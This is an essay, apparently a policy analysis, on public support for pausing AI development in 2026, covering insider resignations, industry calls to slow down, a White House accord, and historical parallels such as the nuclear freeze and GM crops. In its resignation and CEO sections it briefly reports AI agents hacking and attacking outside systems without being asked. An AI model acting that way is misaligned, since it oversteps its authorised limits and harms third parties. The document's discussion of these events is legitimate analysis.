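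Publicity of this kind can backfire. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that tactics such as blocking roads and damaging property attract attention but reduced support for several movements. Observers thought the behaviour immoral and identified less with the protesters. Blocking an office door is milder, but it could have a similar effect.

### Resignations

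Jacob Coxon gave up money as well as a job when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had worked there for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Coxon told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The prospectus for the company's share sale, leaked later that month, described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

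He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he also accused of recklessness. Any slowdown he helped bring about could lower the value of those shares, so his warning went against his financial interest twice. But a researcher with experience at both companies could probably find another well-paid job.

The resignation drew far more attention than any protest. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views after a day, according to Axios, and 169 million after five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received in 2024. Views include people who scrolled past, which takes even less effort than answering a poll.

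Earlier departures drew much less attention. In February, *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma had left a senior safety job at Anthropic because he could not reconcile the work with his values. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June. According to Common Dreams, Jonathan Richard Schwarz also left DeepMind, after seven years, and turned down offers from other AI companies because of the power they were gaining. People who leave after several years have usually received their shares already, so leaving costs them less than it cost Coxon. But the difference in attention probably has more to do with timing, because Coxon left after a summer of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems.

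Support from some of Coxon's former colleagues made his warning harder to dismiss. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon did, but employees usually take some risk when they contradict their employer in public.

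Signing a letter alongside colleagues is safer than speaking out alone. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed one called Pacing the Frontier, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Someone could sign it without thinking that research should slow down yet.

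### When chief executives call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk quickly agreed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

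Coxon was not the only reason for the change of mind. Two days before Coxon resigned, Sloan (2026) noted in *Pacing consensus* that a consensus was forming, and quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons, neither related to polls or marches: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to.

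Anthropic promised to take only one step in Amodei's plan regardless of what its rivals did. It would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The plan would limit the pace of progress through an agreement among companies in democratic countries and then, if possible, one with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought some of this coordination would be legal only with the government's help. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety.

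Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down equally, the leaders keep their lead and go on selling their existing models. That makes a slowdown easier for companies to accept, but it also makes their calls for one weak evidence of sincerity. The June 2026 blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* had already noted that it would be convenient for Anthropic if its rivals paused while it had billions of dollars coming in. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes sceptics who see such warnings as business strategy.

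The companies did later accept some costs. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In late November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, so its new shareholders would bear some of the cost.

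The delay is much better evidence of sincerity than the September statements, because a competitor could use those weeks to catch up. But it is short, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the model would have been ready to train in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see.

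None of this is support for a pause. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that accompanied the delay.

### What would make the call binding?

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise to slow down when it expects breaking the promise to cost more than it brings in. If G is the gain from breaking it, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty, the company keeps its word when q × F > G. Suppose that secretly racing ahead for six months would be worth $5 billion and evaluators would notice 80% of the time. The penalty would then have to be more than $6.25 billion, or more than $25 billion if evaluators noticed only 20% of the time.

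The evaluators Amodei invited in could raise q, especially if they are allowed to publish their findings, but they add nothing to the penalty F except possible embarrassment. A serious penalty would require a law or contract that specifies which training runs it covers, how much slower they must go, and who decides whether a company has complied. "We should slow down" specifies none of these, so nobody could show that a company had broken its word.

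Amodei's second essay goes further towards a binding rule by proposing a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced models. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. That position could cost Anthropic a lot of money if one of its models did serious harm. But until Congress passes such a law, supporting it is also cheap.

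### The charge that the movement is manufactured

Some opponents say the alarm isn't genuine. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, mocked a "small but vocal contingent" that had marched past OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But planning a march with T-shirts and robots doesn't show that the marchers are insincere.

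Wealthy donors support parts of the movement. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which campaigns for AI regulation. But Public First is not a pause group, and Anthropic's chief executive opposes a pause, so the gift is poor evidence that the company is behind the protests.

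The groups that organise marches have much less money. PauseAI UK has a budget of about £100,000 a year, according to a figure published by its director, Joseph Miller. That is between £100 and £200 for each person at its November march, and it also has to pay for staff and every other event.

Donors can pay for campaign staff, advertising and favourable polls, which may make concern look deeper than it is. But pollsters who do not campaign on AI have found similar concern. In Lohmann's model, a subsidy matters if it lowers the cost of protesting. A march with free coaches is weaker evidence of conviction than one where people buy their own tickets, but it is still some evidence, because the passengers chose to go.

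People inside the industry have answered a similar accusation, that talk of extinction is advertising. Coxon wrote in his resignation that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up his shares, which made that easier to believe. Amodei says Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of hype or of trying to write the rules in its own favour. A company could gain from such rules, so Amodei's denial needs more support from actions than Coxon's does.

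### Violence

Two incidents have linked violence to fear of AI. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home, the Associated Press and other news organisations reported.

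No pollster appears to have measured how either incident affected support for a pause. Someone who commits violence risks a lot, but the act is weak evidence of public concern because it takes only one person. It also helps opponents describe everyone who shares the cause as an extremist, which could keep moderates away from the marches where their presence would matter most.

### What cheap support can still do

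Voters can sometimes influence politicians just by answering a survey, without holding a march. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave randomly chosen state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

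Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found a similar pattern over a longer period in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). When both American opinion and policy on an issue changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. This happened more often when the change in opinion was large and lasting, and when the issue was salient. AI is not yet salient for most voters, which weakens the comparison.

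Congress has already sided with the public on AI without any large protest. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had objected. But that vote only left the states' powers as they were, and halting a rich industry would be a much bigger step.

Requiring little of voters can also help a policy. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that laws which impose heavy costs on a few companies and spread small benefits among everyone are hard to pass, because the companies fight harder than the public does. Such laws tend to pass when a scandal or crisis draws attention and a skilled politician takes up the cause. A pause would be this kind of law if its costs fell mainly on AI companies. Its supporters would then need to be numerous and easy to mobilize at the right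 moment, but they wouldn't need to protest regularly.

The rush of sign-ups to PauseAI in September 2026 was a small example of how quickly concern can turn into action. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that protesters were outside Downing Street eight days after Coxon resigned. Politicians used the moment too. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause on AI models and data centres. A poll taken before a shock can show politicians that such a position already has support, even if nobody has yet had to give up anything for it.

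### How Washington has responded

The Trump administration began by removing restrictions on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a January 2025 executive order requiring officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced models. An action plan that July described AI as a race for global dominance, and the White House thought a hands-off policy would help the United States win it.

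On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump brought the heads of the main AI companies to the White House to sign an accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

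Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord creates no legal duties, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so the only penalty in the formula above is damage to a company's reputation. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering making the accord legally binding.

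The accord was a response to a run of safety failures and warnings from insiders, and no mass march came before it. That supports the view that a movement can get official attention without crowds. But the result was a voluntary promise about auditing, and nothing in the accord, as Basu describes it, slows development. On the same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

Congress has done less about the pace of AI. The Sanders-Casar bill has had no reported hearing, and Amodei's proposed law is still an outline. According to Mowshowitz, the three bills Amodei wants Congress to pass now are meant to hold back China's AI development. They would restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, without requiring any American company to slow down.

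## What happened to other causes with broad support?

Other campaigns have had as much public support as the AI pause, or more, and still failed to get the policy they wanted. In the early 1980s, about seven in ten Americans wanted to freeze the nuclear arms race, and for more than twenty years at least eight in ten have wanted background checks on private gun sales. European opponents of genetically modified crops had smaller majorities and smaller protests, yet they got a moratorium that lasted about five years.

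### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American disarmament researcher, published a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for the freeze and opposition of 20%, almost the same as six polls the year before. Support for the Sanders-Casar bill is similar, at 68% to 25%.

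A nuclear freeze would have cost most Americans no money, and New Jersey's ballot measure even included a promise to spend the savings on "human needs and tax reduction". But a freeze could have put the country at a military disadvantage. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* describes a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72% supported a freeze, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength. At least 42% of the public, or nearly six in ten supporters, therefore wanted a freeze only if the Soviets gained no advantage.

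Americans also worried about cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a conservative case against the freeze, points to two decades of polls in which the public opposed agreements that relied on the Soviets to police themselves. These conditions were consistent with the 72%, because Forsberg's freeze applied to both countries and campaigners wanted each to be able to check on the other. Campaigners thought the arsenals were roughly equal, while the Reagan administration thought a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead.

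Many supporters of the freeze did more than answer a poll. Wittner reports that nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, while *Calling to Halt*, a book chapter on the campaign, puts the crowd at about 750,000. If 72% of adults, or about 120 million people, supported the freeze, one supporter in 120 to 160 attended. For the AI walkout of October 2026, the figure was at most one in 34,000. More than 2.3 million people also signed freeze petitions, before it was possible to sign online.

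That autumn, freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, and they won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. About 60% of the votes were in favour, 12 points below the level of support in polls. Voters still gave up little by voting yes. California's measure, for example, only required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials, urging them to propose a freeze to the Soviets.

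### What the freeze movement changed

In August 1982 the House of Representatives replaced a freeze resolution with one Reagan preferred, by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained seats in the midterms, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The resolution set a goal for American negotiators but cancelled no weapons, so members could vote for both it and a bigger arsenal. Later that month the House approved money for the MX, a missile with ten warheads. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a freeze in October.

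Campaigners had hoped voters would punish politicians who opposed a nuclear freeze. In 1982 the Federation of American Scientists thought the freeze could become a "nuclear right to life movement", with the same power to unseat legislators. One group ran television advertisements against ten Republicans in Congress, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*. One of the ten, House minority leader Robert Michel, kept his seat.

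In 1984 the Democrats put a nuclear freeze in their platform, and Reagan won 49 states with 59% of the vote. Support for a freeze was still high in January 1985, when the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that it was almost as popular as cuts to both arsenals, which more than 80% favoured. If 72% of voters still wanted a freeze, at least 31% both wanted one and voted for Reagan, which is more than half of his voters. As early as 1980, 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried in western Massachusetts also voted for a freeze.

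Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, gives two reasons why the freeze didn't decide the 1984 election. Politicians won votes by endorsing it and then watered it down, and in 1983 Reagan proposed an alternative, a missile shield known as Star Wars. Reagan also claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it, but in a poll for TIME, 39% of Americans thought foreign Communists had "duped" its leaders.

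Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement influenced Reagan's arms control policy. Wittner thinks it did. In April 1982, weeks after two senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, he told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

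Protesters may even have supplied one of Reagan's policies. In 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which both sides would give up their medium-range missiles in Europe. According to the History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the banners of European protesters. The administration wanted to undermine its critics, and most observers thought the offer was insincere. But in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated those missiles.

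Other historians, including Paul Lettow, portray Reagan as wanting to abolish nuclear weapons anyway. Maar replies that they neglect domestic politics and cites White House memos from 1982. In one, the national security adviser wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of Reagan's presidency. In another, an aide recommended adopting "freeze language" to win over some of the movement's supporters.

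The memos show that the White House was worried, but a worried government may change what it says without changing its policy. The treaties came after the movement had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow. Wittner gives Gorbachev much of the credit but adds that Western peace campaigners influenced him. If the movement helped to end the arms race, it did so years later and with the help of a Soviet leader nobody could have counted on in 1982.

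### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered, for example to make soya survive a weedkiller. Few Europeans knew or cared about the technology in the 1980s. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

Food scares helped cause the change. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American GM soya began to arrive later that year, and in February 1997 scientists announced they had cloned Dolly the sheep. People had a new reason to distrust officials who called GM food safe, though neither mad cow disease nor Dolly was evidence that it was dangerous.

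Shoppers gave up very little by refusing GM food. Most GM crops helped farmers more than consumers, and supermarkets could buy ordinary soya from Brazil, where GM soya was not yet legal to grow, so people could keep eating the same meals at nearly the same price. Europeans were much more willing to accept genetic engineering in medicine, where refusing it might have meant going without a treatment. Livestock farmers also kept using imported GM soya, which would have been hard to replace.

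Opposition to GM food was shallow at first. From 1996, two British supermarkets sold clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It cost less by weight than ordinary purée and sold well until public opinion turned in 1998.

No protest against GM crops in the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people. Some activists dressed as superheroes and took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, and others undressed at the World Food Summit in Rome. Others took bigger risks by destroying trial crops. In July 1999, 28 Greenpeace volunteers tore up GM maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Sabotage made trials more expensive (guarding a later British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000), but companies also had less reason to test crops they might not be able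 to sell.

Retailers acted against GM food before most governments did. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped them in March 1998, and other large chains followed by the spring of 1999. Supermarkets risked little by removing an ingredient that hardly any customers wanted. Monsanto had more to lose and spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998, but it could not make shops stock the food.

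Governments could also help without passing a new law. Companies could not sell a new GM crop until the European Union approved it, and approval needed a large majority of the member states' weighted votes. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block. The EU approved no new GM crops until May 2004, after it had tightened its labelling rules.

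The effects were still visible in 2018, when European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Nobody can say how much of this the protesters achieved, because the food scares, hostile newspaper coverage and the rise of Green parties in several governments all came at about the same time.

### Background checks for gun buyers

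US federal law requires licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check buyers' backgrounds for problems such as a serious criminal conviction. For more than two decades, polls have consistently found that 80–90% of Americans want to extend these checks to private sales, according to The Trace (2022), a news site that covers gun violence.

A universal background check rule would not burden most people, because they don't buy or sell guns privately. Nevada's version, which voters considered in 2016, required private sellers to complete the sale through a licensed dealer, with exceptions such as sales to close relatives. Sellers who broke the rule could face a year in prison, a $2,000 fine or both, according to JURIST's *California, Nevada, Washington voters approve gun control measures* (2016). Some gun owners also fear that checks would lead to a national gun register, which they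 would mind much more than a trip to a dealer.

Supporters of stricter gun laws have marched in far greater numbers than campaigners for an AI pause. Between 1.2 and 2 million people took part in the March for Our Lives in 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Their demands included universal background checks, but Congress did not require them. It had come closest in 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, when 54 senators supported a bill that needed 60 votes. In June 2022 it passed a narrower law with extra checks on buyers under 21. Campaigners did better in the states. Third Way's *How to Embrace Commonsense Gun Safety Legislation* says that 33% of Americans live in states with expanded background checks.

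Part of the explanation is that few supporters put the issue first. In May 2022, voters in a Monmouth University poll ranked gun control fifth of six issues. Opponents may care slightly more. In a CNN poll that February, 45% of Republican-leaning voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, compared with 40% of Democratic-leaning voters. That difference is too small to explain why a policy with 85% support keeps failing. But politicians worry most about voters who would switch sides over a single issue, and neither poll measured how many such voters there are.

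Many supporters of background checks on all gun sales may not know there is anything to campaign for. In Giffords' *House Battleground Polling July 2024* (2024), 67% of voters said these checks were already required. The Senate is another obstacle, because thinly populated rural states have as many senators as large ones, and most bills need 60 votes out of 100.

### When voters decide for themselves

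The polls may also exaggerate support. Nate Cohn of *The New York Times* compared the results of four state votes on background checks with predictions based on national surveys. According to The Trace, the shortfalls ranged from 22 points in Washington, where 59% voted yes, to 36 points in Nevada, where the measure barely passed. Maine voters rejected their measure by 51.0% to 48.9%, according to the Bangor Daily News' *U.S. voters deliver mixed results on gun control measures* (2016). Money doesn't explain the defeat in Maine, since supporters outspent opponents there by more than four to one.

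The data scientist Jonathan Robinson and the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared results from about 200 state ballot measures with estimates of public opinion in the same states. Robinson described the study in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, an interview with Grossmann (2022). Polls and votes were fairly closely related, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. But very popular proposals tended to do worse in the vote than in the polls, whether they came from the left, like background checks, or from the right, like requiring parents' consent for a minor's abortion.

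One possible reason is status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. In *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) asked some people a standard survey question and others a version which stressed that a yes would change the law. The second version got less support, mainly because it lost the support of people who were unsure or only weakly in favour. They conclude that this bias probably explains only part of the gap. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) offers a different reason, that people find arguments against a measure more persuasive than arguments for it.

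Support in polls sometimes carries over to votes. The Fulcrum reports that 86% of Maine voters approved a ban on foreign spending in elections, after a national survey had found 79% support for the idea. No group comparable to the gun lobby opposed the measure.

A pause with 68% support in the polls would keep its majority after a 12-point loss like the freeze's, but not after a loss of 22 to 36 points. It's unclear which loss is the better guide to how a pause would do. A pause would change the law, but it would also delay the changes AI might bring, so cautious voters might see it as the safe choice. In November 2026, for example, voters who banned data centres from their towns changed local law to keep them as they were.

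### Comparing the three cases

| | Nuclear freeze | GM crops in Europe | US background checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agreed | 72% | 51–81% opposed GM crops in three countries by 1999 | 80–90% |
| Cost to supporters | No money; perhaps a Soviet advantage | Almost none, because of substitutes | None for most people |
| How many acted | Up to a million at one rally | Small protests, some sabotage | 1.2–2 million in 2018 |
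| What changed | A House resolution; disputed influence on later treaties | No new approvals for about five years | Some state laws; no universal federal law |
| Who had to agree | Congress, the president and the Soviet Union | Enough governments to block approval | The House, 60 senators and the president |

The clearest difference between the campaign against GM crops, which succeeded, and the two that failed is that sympathetic governments and shops could give GM opponents what they wanted by refusing to approve or stock GM products. The other two campaigns needed new laws or a treaty, which their opponents could block. The size of the majorities and crowds doesn't explain the outcomes, since GM opponents had the smallest of both. Nor does how much supporters had to give up, since the campaign for background checks failed even though most of its supporters had nothing to give up.

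Three cases cannot establish a rule. The GM campaign was also the only European one, the only one that followed a food scare, and the only one in which shops could act on their own. Any of these could be the real reason it succeeded.

An AI pause would resemble the nuclear freeze if it depended on an agreement with a rival that Americans distrust. Support for AI rules has held up better against the threat of China taking the lead than support for the freeze did against a Soviet advantage, but pollsters have mostly asked about rules rather than a halt. The AI companies' calls to slow down and the accord they signed at the White House also resemble Reagan's change of language.

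Like background checks, a pause has broad support but low salience, and it would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. AI companies have plenty of money to oppose a pause, but there is no sign of a large group of voters who would turn against a politician for supporting one, as some gun owners would over gun control.

The GM campaign is an encouraging precedent for people who want to stop a profitable new technology before it spreads. But Europe could keep out GM food while Americans grew it, whereas a country that paused AI alone would still be exposed to dangerous AI from elsewhere. American companies also need no licence to train a model, so development continues unless somebody stops it. Opponents of AI have won most often against data centres, which do need local permission. The Sanders-Casar bill would likewise require companies to get approval for each advanced AI system, so a regulator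 could stop one by refusing approval.
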